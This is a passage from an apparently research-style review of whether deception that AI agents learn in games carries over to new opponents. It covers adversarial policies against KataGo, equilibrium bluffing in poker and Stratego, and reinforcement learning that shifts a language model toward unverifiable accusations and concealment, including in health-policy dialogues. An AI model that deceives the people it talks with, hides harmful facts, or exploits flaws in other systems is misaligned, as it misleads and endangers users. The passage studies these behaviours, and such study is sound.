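Another of Liu and colleagues' tests comes closer to that question. They tested the self-play model in a game called Truth and Deception against Gemini-2.0-Flash, both new to it. It won 84.0% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the base model without self-play training. The ordinary instruction-trained version of the model, also without self-play training, won 75.5%. In a dice game, the base model won 0.2% and the instruction-trained version 97.6%, which suggests that the base model often failed to follow the instructions. Much of the self-play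 model's apparent gain in Truth and Deception may likewise come from learning how to take part.

### Beating a superhuman Go program without playing well

The clearest case of an exploit learned against one opponent comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move, and more visits generally mean stronger play.

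Wang and colleagues trained a program, the *adversary*, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which amounts to searching for a best response to KataGo. The adversary started from random play and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not inspect its weights. Because a beginner would almost never beat KataGo, Wang and colleagues started with weaker, earlier versions and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved. For the second adversary, they then also increased how much KataGo searched.

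The first adversary, called the pass-adversary, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary claimed one corner and left scattered stones in the large area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as if it had already won, and the adversary passed too. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, the scattered stones kept that area from counting toward KataGo's score, so KataGo lost. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

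Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They trained a new adversary against that program, and it learned a different strategy. This cyclic-adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

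| Adversary | KataGo's search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-adversary | None | 99.9% |
| Pass-adversary, against patched KataGo | None | 0% |
| Cyclic-adversary, against patched KataGo | None | 100% |
| Cyclic-adversary, against patched KataGo | 4,096 visits | 95.7% |
| Cyclic-adversary | 1 million visits | 82% |
| Cyclic-adversary | 10 million visits | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and at ten million it needs over an hour per move even on high-end home hardware. The win rates for one million and ten million visits come from only 50 games each, but they leave little doubt that the attack still works when KataGo searches a great deal.

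Nothing on a Go board is hidden, so the adversary could not deceive KataGo about where the stones were. Instead, KataGo misjudged the position. It typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. The cyclic attack therefore triggered a flaw in how KataGo processed information it had throughout the game.

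People did not share the flaw. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the cyclic-adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The same researcher beat the pass-adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page of game records on the project's website. Wang and colleagues also let the public play the cyclic-adversary on a Go server for a month. Over more than 2,300 games, it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It played badly against people partly because it predicted their moves with KataGo's network, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much.

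These results suggest *non-transitivity* as a test for exploits. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary. If the adversary had won by being better at Go, it would have beaten the amateurs too, so its success depended on something particular to KataGo.

In a game where deceivers and targets have different roles, the equivalent sign is that the ranking of deceivers reverses when the target changes. If a trained werewolf fools an AI villager more often than an ordinary werewolf does, but the ordinary werewolf fools people more often, then training has taught the first werewolf something specific to the AI. The absence of a circle or reversal is weaker evidence that an agent has learned no exploit, because an agent that has learned one but is also strong in general may beat everyone.

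### An exploit of a whole family

The cyclic attack sometimes worked against Go programs other than KataGo. Wang and colleagues played the same adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary plays like a novice and should have won almost nothing. It was also still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so its predictions were often wrong.

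The strategy worked far better when people played it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by someone else, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other people used the strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

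The Go strategy carried over between programs much better than the adversary's way of executing it. A person who understood the strategy could adapt the details to each program, but the adversary would have needed more training to do that. This resembles the intermediate view of learned deception, in which the strategy is general but its delivery is not. However, the Go strategy worked only on similar AIs, not on human beginners.

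A program's weaknesses can change as it learns, so an exploit that works on one version may not work on another. Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic-adversary against earlier saved versions of KataGo. An attack that worked on the latest version also worked well on one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not on a much earlier one. Attacks learned against that early version did not work well on the later ones.

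If language models share weaknesses, as these Go programs do, a deceiver's success against a second AI is weak evidence about whether it can fool people. A weakness shared by many deployed systems would still matter in practice.

### Attempts to remove the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version, even when that version used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved versions, and it won 47% of games with KataGo using 4,096 visits. It still used the cyclic attack, with slightly different moves.

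Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others more thoroughly. KataGo's December 2023 version never lost to the original adversary, but a retrained adversary beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. According to the project's web page *Adversarial policies in Go*, the retrained adversary still won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data, but Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

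Their second defence was an arms race. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. When they played every adversary against every version of KataGo, each side usually beat opponents from earlier rounds, provided KataGo had at least a little search. But the final adversary won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits, after using about a quarter as much computing power in training. A separately trained adversary won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the arms race had made KataGo harder to exploit when it could search more.

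The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. A retrained cyclic adversary beat the new program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, and the original adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits without retraining, so the flaw doesn't come from one network design. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that only faces an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes.

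The cyclic attacks looked much alike to people, who could defend against each about equally easily, but KataGo had to learn them nearly one by one. In Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming*, KataGo's creator said that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, thanks to examples that people added by hand. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations of circumstances to cover with examples, and neural nets don't seem to pick up the general idea from a few cases as people do.

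Defenders can easily stop a deceiver that is no longer training, but a little more training often restores the same basic trick in a new form. In one of Tseng and colleagues' tests, an adversary went from winning no games to winning 92% after further training with 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. A frozen deceiver's failure is therefore weak evidence that it had learned only a narrow trick, and an experiment that tests only the frozen agent doesn't measure how quickly it can recover.

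The KataGo project rates its networks only by games against one another. It uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but warns that the ratings may still be slightly inflated. Such ratings can miss a weakness that all the networks share, since perhaps none of them can exploit it.

### Measuring what survives a change of target

Lanctot and colleagues' formula compares an agent's score with the partner it trained with to its score with partners it didn't train with. An experiment also needs to test an untrained version of the deceiver against the same targets to measure what training added.

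In the invented results below, one model trained as a werewolf against an AI called X, and another trained against an AI called Y. Each number is the percentage of games in which the werewolf avoided being voted out.

| Deceiver | Against AI X | Against AI Y | Against people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Trained against X | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Trained against Y | 45 | 85 | 35 | 55 |
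| Average | 50 | 60 | 25 | 45 |

The share of the trained gain that survives a change of target is:

share kept = (trained − untrained, against the new target) ÷ (trained − untrained, against the training opponent)

Training against X raised the model's escape rate against X by 45 points, from 30% to 75%. The rate against Y rose by only 5 points, from 45% to 50%, so 11% of the gain (5 ÷ 45) transferred to Y. The rate against people rose by 10 points, so 22% of the gain transferred to them. The trained model still escaped twice as often against Y as against people, because Y was easy to fool even before training. Lanctot and colleagues' formula uses only the rates after training, so it would give a loss of (75 − 50) ÷ 75, or 33%, for the move from X to Y, even though 89% of the gain did not transfer.

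The model trained against Y gained 40 points against Y, 15 against X (37.5% as much) and 20 against people (half as much).

The averages make it possible to separate three things that contribute to each result. A deceiver's *general strength* is its row average minus the overall average of 45, so the model trained against Y has a strength of +10 and the one trained against X has +5. A target's *general gullibility* is its column average minus 45, which gives +15 for Y and −20 for people. Adding both to 45 predicts how a deceiver should do against a target if nothing about the match-up is special. Whatever is left over is the *pairing*:

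pairing = actual result − (45 + deceiver's strength + target's gullibility)

When the model trained against X plays X, its predicted escape rate is 45 + 5 + 5 = 55%. It actually escaped 75% of the time, so the pairing is +20. Against Y the prediction is 65% and the pairing is −15, and against people they are 30% and −5. The model trained against Y has pairings of +15 with Y, −15 with X and 0 with people. Opponent-specific exploits would produce this pattern of large positive pairings with the training opponent and negative or zero pairings elsewhere. If training had built only a general skill, the trained models would have high row averages and pairings close to zero.

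These calculations need many games. With 100 games behind each number, the 5-point gain against Y has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 1,250 games for each number, which is easy with AIs but expensive with people. Percentages also understate changes near the ends of the scale. Going from 90% to 95% more than doubles the odds of escaping, while going from 45% to 50% raises them by about a fifth, so researchers may do better to use log odds in the same calculation.

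The untrained model should also know the rules and be able to follow the instructions. Otherwise, learning to play will look like learning to deceive, as with the base model in Liu and colleagues' dice game.

The average depends just as much on which targets are chosen. Suppose researchers add a fourth target that is nearly a copy of X and gives the same results. The average for the model trained against X rises from 50 to 56.25, and the average for the model trained against Y falls from 55 to 52.5. The model trained against X now looks like the better general deceiver, although neither model has changed and the one trained against Y still does better against people. Similarly, the cyclic-adversary would have looked like a strong Go player if it had been tested against a set of programs that all had the same flaw.

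## Bluffing that holds up against any opponent

The adversary that beat KataGo needed a flaw in its opponent, but a deceiver can sometimes do well without one. Some games have a rate of bluffing that no opponent can exploit. An agent that learns this rate by playing copies of itself can use it unchanged against a person.

Bluffing that holds up against any opponent is part of an *equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn described in 1950, is small enough that simple arithmetic can show how an equilibrium protects a bluffer.

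### Three cards and one bet

The deck holds a king, a queen and a jack. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive a card, and the remaining card stays face down. The first player can bet another chip or *check*, which means passing without betting. After a check, the second player can also check or bet. A player facing a bet can *call* by matching it or *fold* by giving up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

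Suppose the first player holds the queen and checks. The second player is equally likely to hold the king or the jack. Betting with the king is safe, because no card beats it. The jack is the lowest card, so the second player can win with it only by betting and having the first player fold. In equilibrium, the second player always bets with the king and bets with the jack a third of the time.

Out of six such hands, the second player holds the king in three and the jack in three, and bets in four: with all three kings and one of the jacks. A bet is therefore a bluff one time in four. The first player can call for 1 chip and stands to win 3, which are the two chips both players put in at the start and the second player's bet. Compared with folding, calling earns an average of:

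¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0

At this bluffing rate, calling and folding are worth the same to the first player, so knowing the rate doesn't help.

At any other rate, one choice is better. The table gives the second player's average winnings, in chips per hand, when the first player checks with the queen.

| Share of jacks used to bluff | First player always folds to a bet | First player always calls | Worse of the two |
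|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One in three | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two in three | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| All | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

An agent trained only against a player who always folds would learn to bluff with every jack. It would earn one chip per hand from that player and nothing from one who always calls, so it would have learned an opponent-specific exploit. An agent that bluffs with one jack in three earns the same amount from both players, and therefore also from anyone who sometimes folds and sometimes calls.

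The protection applies to the policy as a whole, not to each bluff. If the first player switches from folding to calling, the second player's three kings win 2 chips each instead of 1, a gain of 3 chips over the six hands. The one bluff now always fails, losing 2 chips instead of winning 1, and this 3-chip difference offsets the gain.

### Why the protection covers every opponent

The first player won't always hold the queen. If the first player bets, the second player's equilibrium policy is to call with every king and one queen in three, and to fold the jack. Here is the best that any first player can do against the complete policy:

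| First player's card | Best choices | Average result in chips |
|---|---|---|
| King | Bet, or check and then call | +7/6 |
| Queen | Check, and then call or fold | −1/3 |
| Jack | Bet, or check and then fold | −1 |

Each card is equally likely, so the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. A first player can easily do worse, for example by betting with the queen, which loses half a chip on average because the king calls and the jack folds. But no first player can do better, not even a professional or a program with access to the second player's code and every probability in it.

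The same argument works in any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. With u(π, σ) again standing for the average score of π against σ, let π\* and σ\* be an equilibrium. The opponent cannot gain by switching from σ\* to some other policy σ. Because anything the opponent fails to gain is something the bluffer keeps, the switch cannot hurt the bluffer:

u(π\*, σ) ≥ u(π\*, σ\*) for every σ

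This guarantee applies to average results and doesn't ensure a profit. The first player in Kuhn poker loses money in the long run against good play, and an equilibrium policy only limits the loss.

The guarantee also means smaller winnings against weak opponents. Against someone who always folds, bluffing with one jack in three earns a third of what bluffing with every jack would. An agent that could tell what kind of opponent it faced would earn more by changing how often it bluffs, but it would lose the guarantee while it did so.

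### Three players and shared interests

With three players, the last step of the argument fails. A player who switches policies may gain nothing and still hurt the bluffer, because the bluffer's loss can go to the third player. Three-player Kuhn poker, which uses four cards, has a known family of equilibria in which the second player loses 1/48 of a chip per hand. That player can change its policy without leaving equilibrium or changing its own loss, and still shift winnings between the other two. Neither of them can prevent this by playing its own part of the equilibrium.

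Werewolf has a related problem because the villagers share a goal but vote separately. An equilibrium rules out only the improvements that one player can make alone, so villagers who agree beforehand how to vote could hurt a werewolf whose bluffing was safe against each of them individually.

The argument fails even with two players if they share some interests. In poker, an opponent's mistake always helps the bluffer, but in a negotiation it can hurt both sides. Suppose a seller pretends to have another buyer, and the real buyer dislikes pressure so much that it walks away from a deal that would have suited them both. The seller's bluff can be part of an equilibrium and still turn out badly against this buyer.

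### From poker to Stratego

Poker programs provided the early evidence that equilibrium bluffing works in practice. By 2015, Cepheus, from the University of Alberta, was so close to equilibrium in a two-player form of Texas hold'em that a perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game. Libratus later beat top professionals in the harder two-player form with no limit on bets. Pluribus then beat people in the same game with more players, where no equilibrium guarantee applied. But *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) points out that most players fold after the opening round of hold'em, so many of those hands soon had only two players left.

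Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where enemy pieces are but learn their ranks only when pieces fight. The weaker piece then leaves the board. The spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the highest-ranked piece, the 10, if it attacks first.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent called DeepNash entirely by self-play, without data from human games. To keep self-play from cycling between strategies, their training program penalized each player for straying from a reference policy. Once play settled, the program made the resulting policy the new reference and repeated the process. This method provably converges to an equilibrium in simple two-player games with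 opposed interests, but it can only approach one in Stratego.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert human players in April 2022. Perolat and colleagues describe several of its bluffs. In one game, it chased an opponent's 8 with a scout, a piece of rank 2, as a player would with a 10. The opponent lured the scout toward a spy, attacked with the spy, and lost it. In another game, DeepNash advanced its real 10. The opponent apparently took this for a bluff, attacked with an 8, and lost it.

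DeepNash chased 8s with both unknown 10s and weak pieces. If it had used only 10s, the chase would have identified the piece, and if it had used only weak pieces, opponents would have attacked every pursuer. It also passed up material to protect information. In one position it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but never considered the move, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. DeepNash varied its starting arrangements and occasionally left its flag without the usual wall of bombs, which made the flag harder to locate in other games.

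### Recent matches against the best players

DeepNash played at an expert level but was not the best. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, an agent that plays well above the top human level and cost a few thousand dollars to train. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, according to its match archive.

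Niemeijer knew that the agent's strategy was fixed, which gave him one advantage: he could spend the series looking for a weakness and then use it repeatedly. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that the series took place over three weeks and that the agent won 38 of 40 games against challengers at the 2025 world championship. An agent that relied on exploiting habits peculiar to its own copies should have struggled against so many different people, especially a champion with time to study it.

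Before it moves, the agent uses a second neural network to estimate what the opponent's hidden pieces are. It then plays out ways the game could continue from plausible arrangements of those pieces. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that the agent practised on 163 million games, all against itself. The second network is the part most likely to be fitted to those games, since a person might move a spy or the pieces next to a bomb in ways that copies of the agent never would. If that happened against Niemeijer, it didn't hurt the agent much.

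The other recent success comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two armies expand across a grid and try to capture each other's general. Players see only their own territory and the squares next to it. A public scoreboard shows how much land and how many soldiers each side has, but not where they are. A player can feint toward one side while sending the main army unseen along the other.

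Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained their agent from random play, using no human games and basing its reward only on winning or losing. It played only against the current version of itself, without the pool of older opponents that many earlier projects needed. The network that played against people was a running average of the networks from training, which smoothed out abrupt changes between updates.

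That agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, winning 74% and 64% of the games. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder, where it won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. It won 70% of its games against players rated 100 or more.

These records don't isolate deception. Stratego also rewards memory and deduction, and a Generals.io turn lasts half a second, so an agent that can choose well in that time has an advantage over any person. Straka and colleagues describe feints as part of the game but don't report how many the agent made or how often they worked. Still, an agent whose movements regularly exposed its plans would be unlikely to beat the best players at games built around hidden information.

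### Solly at Liar's Poker

The evidence from Liar's Poker is weaker, but Dewey and colleagues report more about the bluffing. They also tested their agent, Solly, against an AI trained to exploit it. In Liar's Poker, each player receives a private row of digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all the hands. A player who bids "four 2s" claims that the hands contain at least four 2s in total. The next player must raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone else challenges, the players count the digits. The bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid was right and pays each opponent one unit if it was wrong.

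A bidder whom everyone challenges can also *rebid*, making one higher bid instead of counting. A player might bid on 2s, be challenged, and then switch to 3s, leaving the others unsure which bid was the bluff.

Solly learned by self-play, using a version of DeepNash's method. Its human opponents were seven players who had learned the game on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s, often playing for high stakes. They played smaller versions of the game, in which each hand had either three digits drawn from 1 to 3 or five digits from 1 to 5. The last column gives Solly's winnings per 100 hands, with the standard error.

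| Opponent | Format | Hands | Solly's win rate | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite humans | Two players, three digits | 100 | 48% | −4 ± 10 |
| Elite humans | Two players, five digits | 100 | 55% | +10 ± 10 |
| Two elite humans | Three players, three digits | 100 | 54% | +17 ± 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | Two players, three digits | 1,000 | 60% | +19 ± 3 |
| OpenAI o3 | Two players, three digits | 1,000 | 55% | +9 ± 3 |
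| AI trained to exploit Solly | Two players, three digits | 1,000 | 44% | −12 ± 3 |

With 100 hands, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so none of Solly's results against people are statistically distinguishable from those of an equal opponent. Even for Solly's best result, in the three-player game, chance would produce a difference at least as large 27% of the time if Solly and the humans were equally good. The human results are consistent with Solly being slightly better or slightly worse than elite players.

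The results against language models are much firmer, but they don't measure how often Solly fooled anyone. In 83% of the hands Solly won against GPT-4.1, it won with a successful bid, meaning that GPT-4.1 had challenged a true claim about the digits. Both language models relied mainly on probabilities and generally played as if nobody was bluffing. GPT-4.1 never used the rebid. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also lost to Solly when they played without help.

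Solly's rebidding is better evidence that it learned to deceive without copying people. In the three-player games, it rebid in about 33% of hands, while each human did so in about 8%. Experienced players had long considered such frequent rebidding a mistake. Solly learned this style of bluffing through self-play, with no human games to imitate. The style didn't cause it to lose to people.

Dewey and colleagues measured how far Solly remains from equilibrium by freezing it and training small networks to exploit it as much as possible. In the two-player game, the exploiter won more from Solly than Solly won from o3. An exact equilibrium policy would have at least broken even against the exploiter when alternating seats. Solly's true weakness may be larger, because a better exploiter might win more.

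Further self-play reduced the weakness. In the three-player game, exploiters won about 1 unit per round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later ones. A player who wins every round with a successful bid would win 2. People had little chance to find the remaining weakness. In each two-player format, five people played 20 hands each against Solly, while an exploiter trained for a million steps.

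A long record against people wouldn't show that an agent holds up against any opponent either, since KataGo was already superhuman when the cyclic adversary beat it. Niemeijer found no reliable weakness in the Stratego agent in three weeks, which is good evidence that people can't easily exploit it but doesn't show that it has no weakness.

In another three-player test, Solly faced two copies of o3. One copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Each copy's bids revealed a lot about its hand, and each copy treated the other's bids as truthful. The copy that sat just before Solly benefited most. Dewey and colleagues call this a subtle form of collusion, although neither copy intended to help the other. Solly had done well against o3 alone, but a policy that is safe against one such opponent may not be safe against two that understand each other's bids.

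### Deceiving people without modelling them

The Stratego and Generals.io agents trained without any human play, yet they hid their plans well enough to beat the world's best players. This contradicts the simplest version of the exploit view, in which deception learned against AIs should fail against humans. It is weaker evidence for the view that training builds a skill at manipulating beliefs, because an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy may bluff successfully without representing what anyone believes.

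DeepNash had no explicit model of its opponent. Perolat and colleagues quote the mathematician John von Neumann, who described real life as partly a matter of asking "what is the other man going to think I mean to do". DeepNash could bluff without working out the answer, because training had already adjusted how often it advanced a scout or a 10 in such positions, and it did so at roughly that rate against any opponent. The researchers use words like "bluffing" because a human observer would naturally describe the moves that way.

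The newer Stratego agent uses a second network to estimate which hidden pieces the enemy has, but a deceiver that models minds would also need to estimate which pieces the enemy thinks the deceiver has. Solly cannot even learn from earlier hands against the same person.

Bluffing can also succeed against an opponent whose beliefs are perfectly accurate. In Kuhn poker, a first player who knows how often the second player bluffs and sees a bet correctly believes that there is a 25% chance of a bluff. If the first player then folds a queen to a jack, the second player has still deceived it under the behavioural definition of Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, because the first player acted as it would have if it had known that it faced a king. Folding was the wrong decision in that hand, but over many hands the 25% estimate exactly matches how often the bets are bluffs. Most of the bluffer's advantage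 comes from hiding information, which should survive a change of opponent better than any other source of success.

The rules also help, because a one-chip bet costs the same and allows the same replies whether the opponent is a person or a program. People may read more or less into the bet, but in a two-player game with opposed interests, misreading it can't push the bluffer's average below the guaranteed level. An accusation in Werewolf has no such guarantee, and the one that deceived target A made target B more suspicious.

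Researchers could test whether a bluffer plays an equilibrium strategy or models its opponent by pairing it with someone who has an obvious habit. In the queen example, an equilibrium player facing a person who always calls would still bluff with one jack in three and earn 0.33 chips per hand. A player that modeled this person would stop bluffing and earn 0.50. If the person then began to fold, only the player that models its opponent would respond, by bluffing again. Solly and the Stratego agent both used fixed policies, so they got their results against people without adapting their deception to each opponent.

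### The objection from the rules of the game

Starace and colleagues accept that Solly deceives its opponents, because it makes bids that misrepresent its hand. But they give it the lowest of their four risk ratings because they consider its deception "inextricable from the formal structure of the game". It depends on a finite list of legal bids, a known number of players with hands of known size, and a challenge that compares each claim with the truth. Deception in ordinary life has none of these. Their view of Solly is an exception to their broader claim that techniques for deception in games transfer to higher-stakes settings.

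They rate agents that deceive in ordinary language as more dangerous. One of their examples is a Werewolf agent trained to make false claims in free text. They argue that the same training process could produce deceptive text elsewhere, even if that network would not work outside Werewolf.

The objection is right that Solly can't write a fraudulent email, since its only moves are bids and challenges. But the question here is whether its bluffing works on new opponents in the same game. Solly learned to bluff against copies of itself and then played roughly evenly with veteran Wall Street players. The Stratego agent also learned against copies of itself, and it went on to beat a world champion.

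The objection does limit how far these results extend to language, even when the question is only about targets. The structure that ties Solly to its game also explains why changing opponents matters so little there. The players choose from the same few moves, their interests are opposed, and self-play can cover most of the situations a person could create. In a conversation, the target can give an answer that no training opponent ever gave, ask someone else for advice, or leave. Nobody has a formula for how often an agent can lie in conversation without any listener being able to exploit it. A language agent therefore has to learn what its listener expects, or rely on the listener expecting much the same as its training opponents did.

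## Language agents trained to deceive, tested on unfamiliar AI opponents

An agent that deceives in ordinary language has no bluffing rate that is safe against every opponent, so only an experiment can show how well it does against a new listener. In a study by He and colleagues, a language model was trained against a single AI, then tested against another. The results were very different for the hidden side and the majority side.

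### Two stages of training

Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a small language model, learned three games. The first was a version of Werewolf in which a villager called the Seer learns each night whether a chosen player is a werewolf. In Undercover, four players share a secret word and two others have a related one, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner". Everyone describes their word without naming it, and the group votes out suspects. In Insider, one player secretly knows a word that the others are trying to guess, and wins if they guess it but then accuse the wrong person of having known it.

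In the first stage, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the turns that GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B took in the 292 games they won. Each of the three had played these games against nine other models, so the turns Qwen3-4B copied had worked against a range of opponents.

Reinforcement learning removed that range. For 180 updates, the model played one seat, frozen copies of its imitation-trained version played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B, a much larger model from Google, played every opponent in every game.

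In the tests, the trained model controlled every player on one team. Its opponents were Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B, a newer Alibaba model that was not used in training. It played the three training games and three new ones (Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon). It played each side of each game from 60 starting deals, for a total of 360 games per side against each opponent.

| Games won by the model (%) | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
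|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden side, against Gemma | 45.8 | 51.9 | 74.4 |
| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8 | 26.7 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Majority side, against Gemma | 26.1 | 44.4 | 61.1 |
| Majority side, against Qwen3.8 | 30.8 | 40.8 | 57.2 |

Reinforcement learning added 22.5 points to the hidden side's win rate against Gemma and nothing against Qwen3.8. The majority side kept 98% of its gain when the opponent changed, gaining 16.7 points against Gemma and 16.4 against Qwen3.8.

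Some of what the hidden side learned worked on a new opponent. Imitation raised its win rate against Qwen3.8 by 10.8 points, more than the 6.1 points it added against Gemma. Over both stages together, the hidden side kept 38% of its gain when it faced the new opponent. The imitated turns came from games against a variety of opponents, which may have helped. But imitation also cut the model's incoherent speeches from 17% to 5%, and speaking coherently helps a werewolf survive longer against any opponent.

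### How firm the result is

Each of these win rates has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 3.6. The true gain against Qwen3.8 could therefore be as high as 7 points, but that is still less than a third of the gain against Gemma, so chance does not explain why the two gains differ.

The size of the gain against Gemma is less certain. He and colleagues chose the version from update 180 because it did best against Gemma on the three new games. By update 240, the hidden side's win rate had fallen to 63.9% against Gemma and 35.6% against Qwen3.8. A second training run with the same recipe matched the first on the training games but won only 38.1% of the new ones at update 180, compared with 54.4% for the first.

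Winning as the hidden side also takes more than deception. In Resistance, two spies among five players can sabotage a mission by secretly playing a fail card, and reinforcement learning raised how often they did so from 64% to 98% of missions. In Chameleon, a caught chameleon still wins if it names the secret word, and the model's success at this rose from 78% to 92%. At update 180, the model won 110 of its 120 games against Gemma as a spy or chameleon. By update 240, it did both things less reliably and won 67. This drop accounts for the entire fall in the hidden side's win rate.

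A caught chameleon's chance of naming the secret word depends partly on whether its opponents have revealed it. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), the collection from which these six games come, reports that even GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o often say the word aloud while explaining their suspicions. Caught chameleons named the word in 63% of games when somebody had let it slip and in 15% when nobody had. If Qwen3.8 reveals the word less often than Gemma does, the hidden side would lose part of its gain against Qwen3.8 even if the model deceived just as well. He and colleagues pool their Qwen3.8 results over all six games, so their figures don't show whether this happened.

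Some of what the model learned did not depend on training against Gemma. He et al. also tried self-play, as in *One Model, All Roles*. After 40 updates, the self-play version won 68.6% of the training games against Gemma, which it had never played during reinforcement learning. This was up from 56.7% after imitation and about the same as the version trained against Gemma had reached after 40 updates. The 68.6% combines games played on both sides, so the gain could come entirely from better play as the majority. Self-play broke down near update 90, when the model began producing endless text.

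### Lies that nobody can check

The hidden side did not simply lie more. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the games and labelled each speech. It was shown every player's role but not which version of the agent was playing. He et al. kept a label only if the words it cited appeared exactly in the speech.

| Share of the hidden side's speeches (%) | Before training | After imitation | Update 180 | Update 240 |
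|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses a player it knows to be innocent | 17 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| States something it knows to be false | 20 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Tells a white lie, such as feigned agreement | 7 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

A werewolf is safer calling a villager suspicious than claiming to have inspected someone during the night, because the real Seer can contradict the claim, while nothing in the record of the game can refute a suspicion. In Resistance, one spy said of a loyal player, "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious." The reward did not depend on whether agents lied, so falsehoods presumably became rarer because those that other players could expose lost games.

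The count of false statements leaves out Undercover, where the hidden players have to talk as though they held the other word. At update 180 they did so in half of their speeches. These are false claims too, and they fit the same pattern because nobody can see another player's word.

A similar change appeared outside the games. *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides scenarios that give an AI agent a goal and a fact that would hurt that goal if disclosed. In one, the agent must win support for a public health policy but is told that the flu shot it is promoting does not work and sometimes causes heart problems. A simulated person then asks about these problems. The agent can be truthful, tell a partial lie (conceal the fact or dodge the question), or falsify (say something untrue). For each version of their model, He and colleagues ran 290 of these dialogues.

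| Version of the model | Truthful (%) | Partial lie (%) | Falsification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| After imitation | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| Update 180 | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| Update 240 | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

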